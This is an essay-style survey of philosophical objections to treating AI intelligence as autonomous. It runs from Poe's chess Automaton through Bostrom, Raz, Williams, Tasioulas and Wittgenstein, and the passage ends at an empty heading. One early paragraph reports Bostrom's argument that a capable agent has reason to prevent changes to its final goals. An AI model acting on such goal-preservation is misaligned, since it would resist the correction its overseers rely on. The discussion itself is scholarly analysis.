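# Humanist and Pluralist Objections to the Idea of Autonomous Intelligence

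## What it means to call intelligence autonomous

Much writing about artificial intelligence (AI) treats intelligence as something a single system has by itself, and counts a system as more advanced the less human help it needs. This way of describing and measuring intelligence is the *autonomy framing*. Humanists reject it because they tie intelligence to human life, and pluralists reject it because they tie intelligence to groups. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how people and machines acquire their abilities, and partly about the word "autonomous", which people use to mean several things.

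An early example of this framing is the Automaton Chess-Player, which Baron Kempelen of Pressburg built in 1769 and the showman Maelzel later took around the United States. A figure in Turkish dress sat at a large wooden box, moved the pieces with its left hand and usually won. Edgar Allan Poe saw it repeatedly and wrote about it in an April 1836 essay, reprinted in *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997). He reported that people of real mechanical talent took the Automaton for a "pure machine", one that played without anyone directing its moves. He granted that if they were right, it was the most astonishing invention in history.

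Before each game, Maelzel opened the doors of the chess Automaton's box in a fixed order and held a candle behind them, so that spectators believed they had seen the whole interior at once. Poe worked out that a man inside could shift his body and legs between compartments as the doors opened and shut, then sit up inside the figure to play. His best evidence was an experiment based on a slight movement under the figure's left shoulder, which always came about two seconds before the arm moved. If the opponent took back his own move within those two seconds, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had not yet changed anything on the Automaton's board. Someone who could see the opponent's table must therefore have decided not to move the arm.

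Poe also argued, wrongly, that a pure machine would win every game, because any principle good enough to win one game would extend to all of them. Chess programs lost to strong players for decades. But he was right that a person was operating this machine. The son of one of the machine's owners explained in print in 1857 that a chess master sat in the cabinet and worked the arm.

The audience saw the same moves whether or not a man sat in the box. But if a man was inside, the moves were not the machine's achievement, so the audience's admiration depended entirely on the absence of human help. Poe compared the chess-playing Automaton with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, which he described as computing and printing astronomical tables without the intervention of a human mind. He ranked this below playing chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the data, while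 no move in chess follows necessarily from the one before. But people had designed Babbage's machine, chosen the tables and supplied the data, so it worked without human help only while it was running.

### Three senses of autonomy

*Operational autonomy* means acting for some time without human input or approval. A thermostat that keeps a house at twenty degrees overnight has it, and so did Babbage's machine. A system has more of it the longer it can run and the fewer approvals it needs.

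*Goal autonomy* is setting or revising one's own final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. A banker who has lived for money and, on reflection, comes to care about nursing the sick has exercised it. Changing a plan is not enough. A navigation program that reroutes a driver around a traffic jam changes a subgoal but keeps the same destination.

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gives a reason to think that very capable agents would seldom use goal autonomy even if they had it. An agent whose final goals change tomorrow will do less for the goals it has today, so it has a reason now to prevent the change. Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others check that it has this goal, so that they will trust it in a bargain. Or it might already want to become an agent motivated by compassion.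 He adds that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are.

*Self-sufficiency* means having abilities that do not come from other agents, past or present. Real examples are hard to find. An imaginary one is a chess player that formed by chance this morning from stray atoms, already able to play. A newly hatched turtle comes close because it heads for the sea without being taught, but it inherited that behaviour from earlier turtles.

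Each of these can occur without the others. The thermostat has only operational autonomy, since it does not choose the temperature and its makers gave it everything it can do. A prisoner who needs a guard's permission to cross a room has little operational autonomy, but can still decide what to live for, and does so in a language learnt from other people. If the chess player made by chance cannot revise its wish to win and needs approval for every move, it has only self-sufficiency.

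The distinctions matter because people easily confuse evidence for one kind of autonomy with evidence for another. Running unattended for a week is not evidence that a program chose its own purpose. The program may also need no human supervision while it works, even if it learnt everything it knows from human writing.

### The framing in AI research

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition attributes the ability to the systems, measures it against human workers, and requires the systems to need little help to count as AGI.

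OpenAI's Charter does not define "autonomous". Operational autonomy is the natural reading, since an employer who gives a machine a job wants it done without supervision. Goal autonomy fits badly with the rest of the Charter, in which the company promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity and offers to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned" project that comes close to building it first. OpenAI seems to hope for systems that work alone towards goals that people have set. Its *Built for broad benefit* makes this division of labour explicit. The company expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and it gives people the long-term role of "deciding what is worth doing".

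The Charter contains the clearest version of this framing, but it doesn't fully represent the company's views. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy. When the company published new principles in 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summarized the change as less AGI and more attention to questions of power. Those principles, published in OpenAI's *Our principles*, include the statement that "society and technology co-evolve", which many pluralists would readily endorse.

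*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares definitions of AGI and human-level AI and finds no agreement among them, but several, like OpenAI's, credit results to the machine by itself. An "employment test" from 2005 measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that programs can do acceptably. Another test requires a system to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 over several months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested sending a machine into an average American home to make coffee. All three tests score only the machine and leave out what other people contributed beforehand (the training, the capital, the kitchen).

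Some AI researchers call a related, more technical definition the *standard model*. It defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. The idea is old. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends, and mathematicians and economists later worked out what it means to choose the best means when the outcome is uncertain.

In practice people write down the objective and the machine looks for a way to reach it. For a route planner the objective consists of a destination and a cost for each stretch of road, and the program searches for the cheapest sequence of roads that gets there. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, needs a reward *r* for every step and a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1. The program then learns a rule of action that makes the expected value of

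*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

as large as possible. With a *γ* near 0 it cares almost only about the next reward; with a *γ* near 1 it will give up a good deal now for the sake of later.

In the standard model, the machine acts by itself, but its designers choose its ends. This implies nothing about whether the machine is self-sufficient. An "agent" is anything that perceives and acts, which includes companies and nations as well as people and thermostats. A pluralist therefore cannot refute the model just by pointing out that firms solve problems no employee could solve, because the firm itself can be the agent. The model does not address where an agent's objectives and abilities came from, or whether the objectives are worth achieving.

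Bostrom turned that last omission into an explicit claim, the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. One such agent wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and it could be arbitrarily intelligent.

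The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns what is possible in principle. Bostrom does not claim that engineers could easily give a powerful system any goal they liked, and he notes that giving it a goal that respects human beings might be hard even for someone who knew how to build the rest of the system.

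Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he separates it from rationality in any richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be a superb planner. He treats moral knowledge the same way. Even if every fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and act on them, an agent might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. The orthogonality thesis is very hard to deny once a critic has accepted this definition of intelligence, so the promising objections are to the definition itself.

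### Three commitments

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticize what they call "actually existing AI", a phrase modelled on "actually existing socialism". They mean AI as companies fund and build it, together with the future those companies say they are working towards. They do not object to particular techniques and grant that many of them are useful. They also do not target AGI, partly because many of them think the idea is too poorly defined to oppose.

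They find three commitments in the mission statements of three organisations. OpenAI's statement is the Charter definition. For DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, they quote co-founder Demis Hassabis: "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else." For Facebook's AI laboratory, they quote the goal of its founder, Yann LeCun, "Human-level AI."

*Human competition* is the aim of matching and then surpassing human abilities, as if these formed a single general level. *Autonomy* is the ideal of a machine that works independently of human input and oversight, and the habit of measuring success by that independence. Siddarth and colleagues illustrate it with Poe's sentence about the pure machine, which opens their paper. *Centralization* is the concentration of money and decision-making in a small group of AI engineers. They see it as a practical consequence of the other two commitments,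 because a machine looks more autonomous when fewer people are visibly involved in making it.

Their evidence for the autonomy commitment is uneven. The word "autonomous" appears only in OpenAI's statement. They take Hassabis to imagine an intelligence that solves everything else on its own, though his slogan could just as well describe people using a tool. They concede that LeCun's goal shows the commitment least, and point instead to the rest of his work. They also name exceptions inside the same companies. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, worked on a problem that computers already handled better than people, and its results were useful to medical scientists. OpenAI's Copilot, as they knew it in 2021, was a partner for a human programmer. So the three commitments describe a strong tendency in the industry, but not everything its laboratories were doing even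 in 2021.

Siddarth and colleagues shift between two of the three senses of autonomy. They set out to criticize operational autonomy, in which a machine works without human input or oversight. But when they argue that intelligence is "social and relational", they are denying that it is self-sufficient. A reader can accept this and still expect machines to work for weeks without supervision. Siddarth and colleagues come closer to the operational question in a note on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposed in 2019 that machines should remain uncertain about their goals and keep checking with people. They observe that this proposal already gives up much of the ideal of autonomy. It reduces operational autonomy by making the machine check with people more often, but the ends remain human ones, as they are in the standard model.

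### Two objections and four pluralisms

According to the humanist objection, value and meaning depend on human life, on what people need, care about and do together. Calling something intelligent partly means judging that it does well at something worth doing, so nobody can understand or judge intelligence apart from human life. An early humanist source is the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). *The Limits of Computation*, a later journal article, attributes to the book the view that human thought cannot be reduced to logical functions.

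The pluralist objection is that intelligence belongs to groups, cultures and institutions, which hold and pass on far more than any one member could work out alone. On this view, no person or machine is intelligent independently of others, so no intelligence is fully autonomous.

The humanist and pluralist objections differ in how they apply to Bostrom's example of an intelligent agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand. A humanist doubts that counting sand offers any scope for brilliance. A pluralist can accept the goal but asks from whom the agent learned to count.

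Many authors hold both objections, so the labels apply to arguments rather than to people. Siddarth and colleagues make the pluralist claim that intelligence is collective, but they also complain that contests between people and machines discourage people from seeing "value in our humanity". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues likewise hold both that every definition of intelligence involves human values and that intelligence is social.

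"Pluralism" needs more care, because writers on AI use the word for four different claims:

- **Collective intelligence.** Groups, and not isolated individuals, are what is intelligent in the first place. The pluralist objection rests on this claim.
- **Many kinds of intelligence.** Intelligence takes several forms that have no common measure. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) uses the word in this way, and contrasts it with the realist belief in one universal computational process. Belief and method can differ here: a realist may still test systems field by field, because no universal measure works yet.
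- **Many values.** People have many different things worth pursuing, and no single scale ranks them all. Siddarth and colleagues touch on this when they write of the plurality of human goals, but they do not argue for it at length.
- **Dispersed control of technology.** Many people and institutions should decide where technology goes, and not a few laboratories. Siddarth and colleagues call their programme for this "digital plurality", and they cite Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy as successes to build on.

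None of these claims entails any of the others. An octopus and a human being may have quite different kinds of intelligence even if each thinks alone. A state planning office pools the knowledge of thousands of people and puts it under one command, so intelligence can be collective while control is centralized. Someone who believes in many values may want a single wise judge to balance them. A good political case for spreading control over AI more widely would stand even if intelligence turned out to belong to individuals.

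## Does value depend on human social life?

The humanist objection rests on an argument about value, which runs as follows:

1. Values exist only through social practices that sustain them.
2. Those practices are human.
3. Whether an intelligence succeeds depends on values.
4. Therefore no intelligence succeeds apart from human social life.

The idea that value depends on human social life is appealing in the case of chess. A program's win counts as a success only because people invented the game, agreed on its rules and came to care about playing it well. If every success is like this, then even a machine that needs no help while it works depends on people for anything it does to count as a success.

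Someone who accepts the standard model will resist the third premise, because on that model a machine that counts sand grains flawlessly is a complete success. By success, humanists mean success worth having. Whether intelligence includes judging goals is a separate dispute, but people who build and buy machines do care whether the results are worth having. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas makes this point about AI in general in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), where he writes that choices about developing and using AI make sense only as fallible attempts to pursue values such as knowledge, health, justice and security.

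The first premise causes most of the difficulty because it can mean four things. Suppose a chess program keeps playing against itself after the last human has died, and finds a beautiful combination of moves.

| Reading | What practices do | The program's combination |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | They brought values into being | Still a success, because people once made chess |
| Upkeep | They keep values in being | No longer a success, because nobody plays or cares |
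| Access | They are how anyone comes to know about values | A success, but only something that had learnt the standards of chess could recognize it |
| Standpoint | They give people the only outlook from which they can judge | A success by the standards of the living people who imagine the case |

Only the origin and upkeep readings concern whether values exist. The access reading, if correct, implies at most that nobody could recognize a machine's success without having learnt from human life. The standpoint reading supports the conclusion that people can judge a machine's success only by their own standards. Neither conclusion means that no intelligence succeeds apart from human social life.

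### Values with a history

In *The Practice of Value*, based on lectures at Berkeley, the legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) defends a limited version of the origin reading. He calls it the *social dependence thesis*, which has two parts. According to the special thesis, some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once did. According to the general thesis, all values, with some exceptions, depend on social practices, either in this way or by depending on other values that do. Raz is concerned with intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake. The value of food as a means of survival, by contrast, is instrumental and depends partly on what food does to the body.

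For Raz, a practice sustains a value when people act roughly as they would if they knew about the value, and do so because they openly believe that acting this way is worthwhile. They need not understand the value itself. Suppose villagers stop work one day a week because they think a river spirit demands it. The spirit doesn't exist, but resting together has real value, and their custom sustains that value. Raz keeps the link between practice and value loose partly so that people can later reinterpret a value they already have.

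Raz's main example is opera. Nobody could excel at opera before it existed, and it needs composers, singers, schools and audiences. Nobody can describe opera neutrally first and ask afterwards what would make it good, because part of what makes something an opera is that it succeeds or fails by how well words and music enrich each other. A person who doesn't know this doesn't yet understand what an opera is. So the people who created the art form also created its kind of excellence. Raz asks whether it makes sense to think that Haydn, when he transformed the string quartet, discovered an excellence that had always been there unnoticed, and he expects his audience to say no.

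Once such a value exists, it doesn't need the practices that created it to continue. The practices around Greek tragedy disappeared long ago, but its forms of excellence still exist, and people can learn about them from surviving texts. Raz therefore accepts the origin reading for values of this kind and rejects the upkeep reading.

Raz's thesis is not relativist, because he holds that a value applies everywhere once it has come into being. Greek tragedy, for example, is not excellent only for Athenians. Nor does the thesis commit him to approving of whatever a society does. The practices that make friendship possible also make betrayal possible, and a practice is only a necessary condition for a value, so critics remain free to argue that a particular practice sustains something worthless or evil. Raz also denies that things are valuable because people approve of them. Flowers make a suitable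 birthday present partly because other people give them, but other people's admiration is no part of why lilies are beautiful, even though nobody would value lilies as people do without having grown up in some culture.

Raz exempts four classes of value from the special thesis. The pure pleasure of a sensation needs no practice, and neither does the beauty of a sunset, though appreciating it may take a good deal of culture. Many values that make other values possible are exempt too. People can be free, for example, without anyone having noticed that they are. Finally, no practice determines which beings have value in themselves, as people and other valuers do. (A *valuer* is any being that can recognize and respond to value.)

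Raz then brings two of these classes back under the general thesis. Freedom allows people to pursue friendship, art and politics, so it would have little point if there were no such things to pursue. The same is true of being a valuer. He acknowledges that he is using "depend" in a different sense here. Freedom may exist without any practice, but it depends on practices for its point, and he thinks the claim about point is the more important one. Only pure sensory pleasure and the beauty of nature remain outside the general thesis.

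The first premise of the value argument is therefore stronger than anything Raz defends. His thesis fits programs that play chess, write operas or draft laws, because people created the standards by which those programs succeed. It fits machines that relieve pain or protect landscapes much less well. Raz does not supply the second premise either, because he says that beauty has no point without people "or other valuers" to appreciate it.

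### The human standpoint

Bernard Williams was one of three philosophers who responded to the Berkeley lectures when they appeared as a book in 2003. His own work comes closer to the standpoint reading. *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2006) begins with the old idea that human beings have a definite importance in the universe. Many Renaissance writers thought this importance was high. Luther thought human beings were hideously fallen, but he assumed that their fall mattered absolutely. When Bertrand Russell dwelt on the tininess of the earth and the pitiless expanse of space, he was still ranking humanity on the same scale, but almost at the bottom.

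Williams rejects the scale of cosmic significance because he thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which human activities could pass or fail. These activities matter from the human point of view, which is unsurprising, since the people who ask whether they matter are human. He defends giving human beings special treatment on the same ground. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking how clever or self-aware the victims are. They are claiming only that humans matter more "to us", not that humans matter more to the universe.

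The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer regards this preference as a prejudice. *Science and Speciesism* recounts that his 1975 book *Animal Liberation* defined *speciesism* as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. He drew on Henry Sidgwick, who held that one individual's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". By this standard, being human is no better a reason for special treatment than being white.

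This objection affects only part of the value argument. Even if all values began in human practices, it wouldn't follow that human interests count for more than animal ones. Campaigning for animals is a human practice, and it could support a standard by which a pig's suffering counts as much as a child's. The objection applies to Williams because he defends a preference for humans.

Williams replies that racism and the preference for humans have different structures. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or morals of black people. People who say "he's a human being" don't usually offer a further reason of this kind. Real differences between humans and other animals, such as language and literature, do not explain the preference, since it is hard to see why having a literature should determine which beings may be eaten.

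Routley and Routley (1979), in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, set three conditions for any trait that might justify reserving moral concern for humans. All properly functioning humans, including infants, must have it, no other creature may have it, and it must explain why humans may use creatures without it as mere instruments. They considered about thirty candidates, including laughing, making jokes and knowing that one will die, and found none that met all three conditions. Rationality fails because many people lack it if it means proving theorems, and many animals have it if it means solving practical problems. They also ask why reasoning, on either definition, should qualify a creature for moral concern when the ability to mix concrete does not.

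Williams can accept all of this. He agrees that no special trait justifies the preference, and he concludes that "human being" was never standing in for such a trait. The Routleys mainly attack the view that nonhuman things count only when they serve human interests, and Williams doesn't hold that view. He thinks concern for animals is part of being humane, and he concedes that critics of speciesism are quite often right about particular policies.

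Williams also turns the demand for reasons back on Singer, who thinks it more serious to kill a being that is self-aware, rational or autonomous. Williams asks why these properties should matter when being human does not. If they matter because people care about them, people care about humanity too. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, Singer is relying on a cosmic scale of value again. Singer answers that persons can suffer in special ways, so Williams turns to suffering. Utilitarians often imagine an ideal observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally, and they treat people's narrower sympathies as a bias to correct. Williams thinks that anyone who really took on all that suffering, even for a moment, and acted on it would annihilate the planet. He concludes that people must care unequally to stay sane.

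The argument about the observer is the weaker part of his reply. A utilitarian can use the observer to compare outcomes without trying to feel everything at once, and an observer who feels the world's joy as well as its suffering has a reason to spare the world. The contrast with racism is more convincing, but it depends partly on animals being unable to ask humans to justify themselves. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau defends Williams against the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who accuses him of understating the likeness to racism and ignoring how arbitrary species membership is. In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, Diamond (2018) argues that some critics, including Singer, have misunderstood Williams's essay.

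Even if Williams is right, his view gives the value argument only modest support. People judge from a human standpoint, but it doesn't follow that only human things have value. When people call a machine successful, they apply human standards because the universe has none of its own.

### Pain, extinction and aliens

A dinosaur with a broken leg was in pain long before people existed, and the pain was bad for it. No social practice created or sustained that badness. Raz's exemptions include sensory pleasures. He doesn't mention pains, but the same reasoning applies to them. The access reading has some truth here, since a vet needs training to recognize pain in a lizard, but the lizard needs no training to feel it.

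A machine on an uninhabited island that finds injured seabirds and sets their broken wings would go on doing some good after everyone who built it had died. A humanist can reply that people gave the machine its aim and that people call the result good. Both points are correct, but the birds would be better off whoever gave the machine its aim and whether or not anyone called the result good. This is a counterexample to the conclusion that no intelligence succeeds apart from human social life, at least if that conclusion means that the worth of the result depends on human practices.

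The best-known test of whether value depends on people is the last man example. In the version told in the Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment the last man on earth*, one human being is left and the species will certainly die with him. He spends his remaining time killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find, efficiently and painlessly. He seems to be doing something wrong, even though no human interest suffers. Richard Routley, who co-wrote the paper on chauvinism, made the example famous. His *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic* (1973) attacked human-centred ethics and argued that various nonhuman things, even things that cannot feel, have intrinsic value. Lamb's *The Last Man* credits that paper with introducing the example to contemporary readers, but notes a striking antecedent.

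If the last man is doing wrong, then things do not matter only because they serve human interests. His wrongdoing would also count against the upkeep reading. Most of what he destroys would have outlived him, but on that reading none of it would have had value after his death. The origin reading fits the case better, because Raz can say that the beauty of a forest never depended on a practice and that some animals may be valuers. But Raz also thinks there is not much point to value that nobody can appreciate, so it is hard for him to explain why it would be wrong to burn the last forest on a planet where only plants would survive. Williams could explain this more easily, because people alive today can care about what happens to forests after humanity is gone, and can condemn the last man from their present point of view.

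The case is also a problem for some critics of human-centred ethics. The last man painlessly does roughly what Williams thought a person would do if they took on all the world's suffering, so anyone who thinks that only suffering matters should approve. A utilitarian who also counts the animals' lost pleasures can object, but not on behalf of the plants. It is unclear how much the case shows, because the sense that he does wrong is much stronger for whales than for microbes, and part of it may be distaste for a man who would choose to spend his last days like this.

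A society on another planet might compose works of art out of smells, with schools, masters and long disputes about style. These practices could sustain a form of excellence, as human practices sustained opera. Raz's special thesis would hold there, but the second premise would be false, since the practices would not be human. An alien could be a brilliant composer of smells without any connection to human life. Raz would add that this excellence, once it existed, would be real for everyone, including people who could not perceive it.

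Routley and Routley attack a closely related argument in which the same premise fails. Its premises are that the preferences of valuers determine what is valuable, that the interests of valuers determine their preferences, and that all valuers are human. It concludes that human interests determine what is valuable. They accept that the argument is valid, but reply that it is at best an accident if all valuers are human, and probably not even true. Replacing "humans" with "persons" makes the premise safer, but then the conclusion is no longer about humans. The premise that interests determine preferences is also doubtful, because someone may want a remote reef to survive even though she will never see it and gains nothing from it.

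A humanist could respond by replacing "human" with "social" throughout the value argument. The conclusion would then be that no intelligence succeeds apart from some society, which might be made up of aliens or even machines. This version is easier to defend, but it is no longer a humanist argument.

Williams can grant that aliens have real values. He imagines benevolent visitors who are much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly remove people's prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate and others would resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams argues that the resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea people already have, loyalty to their own species. People never need to spell it out in real life, because no other creature on earth can appeal to loyalty to a different species. He then supposes that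 the visitors, after careful and fair-minded study, decide that this part of the universe would be better without human beings. Someone determined not to judge from a human standpoint might have to agree with them. For Williams, the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

This is a strong reason to distrust attempts to abandon the human standpoint. But people who choose a side out of loyalty may still wonder whether that side is right.

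### Creating values or discovering them

Moral realists hold that some claims about value are true whatever anyone thinks or does, and they take the dinosaur's pain as the most obvious example. They object that the value argument rests on a confusion between discovering a value and creating it. Raz himself considers a version of this objection. Sublime mountains were beautiful before anyone had the concepts and sensitivities to appreciate them, so perhaps practices always give people access to values and never create them.

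His answer is opera, whose excellence seems to have begun with the practice of composing it. A realist can reply that it was always true that anyone who combined words and music in this way would make something worth having. The first opera composers did not create this truth, just as the first bridge builders did not create the laws of mechanics. Raz holds that a cultural value exists only if it is possible for something to have it, and that nobody can write a good opera unless there are people who know what opera is and try to write one. Both sides agree that there were no operas before the practice and that there have been real standards for them since. They disagree about whether those standards always existed. This disagreement makes little difference to judging a machine that composes operas, since it must meet the same standards in either case.

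A realist can ask a more damaging question about what separates good practices from bad ones. Duelling had elaborate rules and its own standard of honour. Raz can reply that a practice is never sufficient for a value, and that people may use all their powers of argument to condemn one. But the reasons that condemn duelling can't all come from duelling. The best humanist reply is that they come from elsewhere in human life, such as the grief of widows and what the dead men might have done, and that people have no standard beyond human life to appeal to.

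That is a plausible account of how people criticize their practices. A realist can accept it and still deny that truths about value depend on the people who argue about them, just as stars don't depend on the telescopes astronomers use to study them. Williams's denial that there is a cosmic point of view doesn't refute this kind of realism either, because a realist can say that pain is bad without supposing that such a point of view exists.

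The part of the value argument that survives is narrower than its conclusion. Success at activities that people invented depends on practices that once existed, and people always judge machines by standards that someone learnt in human life. Much of what humanists want to say about AI requires only these two claims.

### A humanistic ethics for AI

Tasioulas develops his humanistic ethics against the view that the right action is the one that most satisfies human preferences. He finds this view in Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and, more loosely, among economists and governments. He thinks the objections to it are fatal. The view implies that feeding a few Christians to the lions would be right if enough bloodthirsty Romans enjoyed the show. Preferences may also come from prejudice, false information or adaptation to oppression, and part of ethics is asking what one ought to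 prefer. So although Tasioulas ties ethics closely to human life, he doesn't think that people make things valuable by wanting them.

Tasioulas begins with the variety of values. A good life may include achievement, understanding, friendship and play, and morality includes justice, charity and the common good. These values can't be measured on a common scale. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery even if no single career is best for her. Many decisions that institutions now hand to algorithms also have no single best answer. In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat a bail decision essentially as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. Tasioulas objects that the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused person's dependants matter too. Two judges who weigh these considerations differently may both decide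 reasonably. If so, a test that allows only one correct answer will count some good decisions as errors.

Tasioulas also argues that people care about how a decision is made as well as what is decided. In cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be all that matters, and patients can be largely indifferent to whether a doctor or a program makes the diagnosis. Criminal sentencing seems different, because even if a robot judge were less biased and more consistent than a human one, something important would be missing. A machine has no share in human solidarity, and nobody can hold it accountable as they can a human judge. Tasioulas connects this to an ideal of reciprocity among citizens, which he considers central to the rule of law.

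This argument challenges the autonomy framing more directly than the value argument does, and it requires no theory of where values come from. If progress means needing less human help, a court that sentences people without human involvement is more advanced than one that keeps its judges. On Tasioulas's view, removing the judge may remove part of what made the sentence a good one. However, he supports the contrast with cancer largely by appealing to intuition, and a defendant who expects a harsh or prejudiced judge might reasonably choose the machine. Tasioulas can accept this, because he thinks the competing considerations have to be balanced and does not expect one solution to be best overall.

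The last element of Tasioulas's account is participation. He thinks a good life consists largely in engaging successfully in worthwhile activities. If well-being were just pleasure or satisfied preferences, a government could provide it by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. Work is one of the main worthwhile activities for many people, so a basic income would not fully compensate them for losing their jobs unless they could find the same fulfilment in art, friendship, play or religion. He makes a similar case for democracy. In a 2021 poll, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. Even if the AI made better decisions, citizens would lose a process that affirms them as free and equal members of a community.

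The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues against measuring people by machine performance. OpenAI's Charter compares systems with humans at economically valuable work. This comparison measures people as well as machines, but only on the work it includes. A hospital that compares nurses with software on the speed and accuracy of their record-keeping will learn something useful, but nothing about how a nurse sits with a frightened patient. If it uses the comparison to decide pay and staffing, it may end up with fewer nurses who are good at that. The comparison itself is harmless enough. A forklift lifts more than any warehouse worker, and nobody concludes that forklifts are superior to people. The mistake is to treat the tasks that machines can share as the whole of what people are good for.

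### Where human dignity comes from

Arguments like these assume that human worth doesn't depend on how well people perform. Humanists agree on this but disagree about the reason. Tasioulas discusses Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose narrator, an "Artificial Friend", comes to think that a person is special because others love them. Tasioulas finds this circular, since it is unclear how being loved by others could give someone value unless those others already had value. The idea also seems to imply that people whom nobody loves have no dignity. Basing dignity on social practice raises the same problem, because a society can exclude some people from its practices of respect.

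One response is to ground dignity in a love that reaches everyone equally. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". It belongs to a tradition in which people have dignity simply because they exist, as beings whom God created in his image and loves. Catholics who hold this view can agree with secular humanists that a person's worth doesn't depend on their output. But they cannot accept that all values exist through human practices, because they believe people would have dignity even in a society whose practices denied it.

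Tasioulas thinks that appealing to God raises serious metaphysical and ethical difficulties, and he leaves open whether a broadly naturalistic account can do better. He adds that such an account could allow that other animals have a dignity of their own. Raz, who does not favor religious accounts of value, also thinks the worth of persons is among the things that need no practice to sustain them. Williams offers no foundation of this kind and thinks none is needed, because human beings already matter to one another.

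## Does meaning depend on shared human practice?

Language is a human invention too, and chatbots depend on it. A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. If words have meaning only within a human practice, then either the program takes part in that practice or it produces strings of letters that look like sentences but mean nothing.

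People often confuse the question of what makes words mean something, for example what makes "elm" stand for elms, with the question of what makes anything matter to whoever uses the words. When a bank's computer prints "We are sorry for your loss" on a letter to a widow, the sentence has its ordinary meaning, though nothing matters to the computer. A dog whining at a closed door badly wants to get out, even though it has no words.

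### Following a rule

The best-known argument that meaning needs a shared practice comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Suppose Anna and Ben learn to continue a series by adding 2, practicing only with numbers up to 1000, and their answers always match. When their teacher asks them to continue past 1000, Anna writes 1002, 1004, 1006. Ben, like the pupil in Wittgenstein's example, writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is going on as before.

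Everything they wrote earlier fits two different rules. If *aₙ* is the *n*th number in the series, Anna's rule is

*aₙ* = 2*n*

and Ben's is

*aₙ* = 2*n* when *n* is at most 500, and *aₙ* = 4*n* − 1000 when *n* is greater than 500.

The rules give the same first 500 numbers and differ from the 501st onwards.

Anna is right, but it is hard to say what makes her right. Past answers don't settle it, because they fit both rules. The words "add 2" don't settle it either, because Ben takes them to mean what other people would express as "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that", and he could misunderstand any further explanation in the same way. Anna's habits show only what she will write, which could be wrong. If she tended to slip with large numbers, her slips would still be mistakes. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke concluded that no fact about a person considered alone makes it true that she means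 one rule rather than another. The problem affects every word, since people apply words like "red" and "game" to things they have never seen.

On the community reading of Wittgenstein, which Kripke made famous, a group's shared practice determines what counts as following a rule correctly. People who use "add 2" teach it to each other, check each other's answers and treat 1004 as a mistake. Ben is wrong by the standard of that practice, and someone who had never belonged to any practice could not be right or wrong at all.

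Critics reply that a community has also given only a finite number of answers, so the same doubt arises about which rule the community is following. A defender can accept this and say that there is no deeper fact than people agreeing enough to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, two leading interpreters of Wittgenstein, deny that the practice must be shared. They think Wittgenstein requires only a regular practice with ways of checking, which a lifelong castaway could have if he kept a chart and used it to correct himself. Neither the community reading nor Baker and Hacker's requires the practice to be human.

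A language model is in much the same position as Anna. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what it is likely to write, but not what it ought to write. The same is true of the cells in Anna's brain, so the argument gives no special reason to deny that machines can mean things. Whether a machine can mean things depends instead on whether it belongs to a practice. People do correct language models. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), developers train a model to predict text and then adjust it using answers that people have ranked. But people also correct clocks, so being corrected is not enough to make something part of a practice. A pupil, unlike a clock, can accept a correction, dispute it or correct somebody else. When a chatbot apologizes for a mistake, it may be accepting a correction or only producing the words that usually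 follow a complaint.

### Membership of a society

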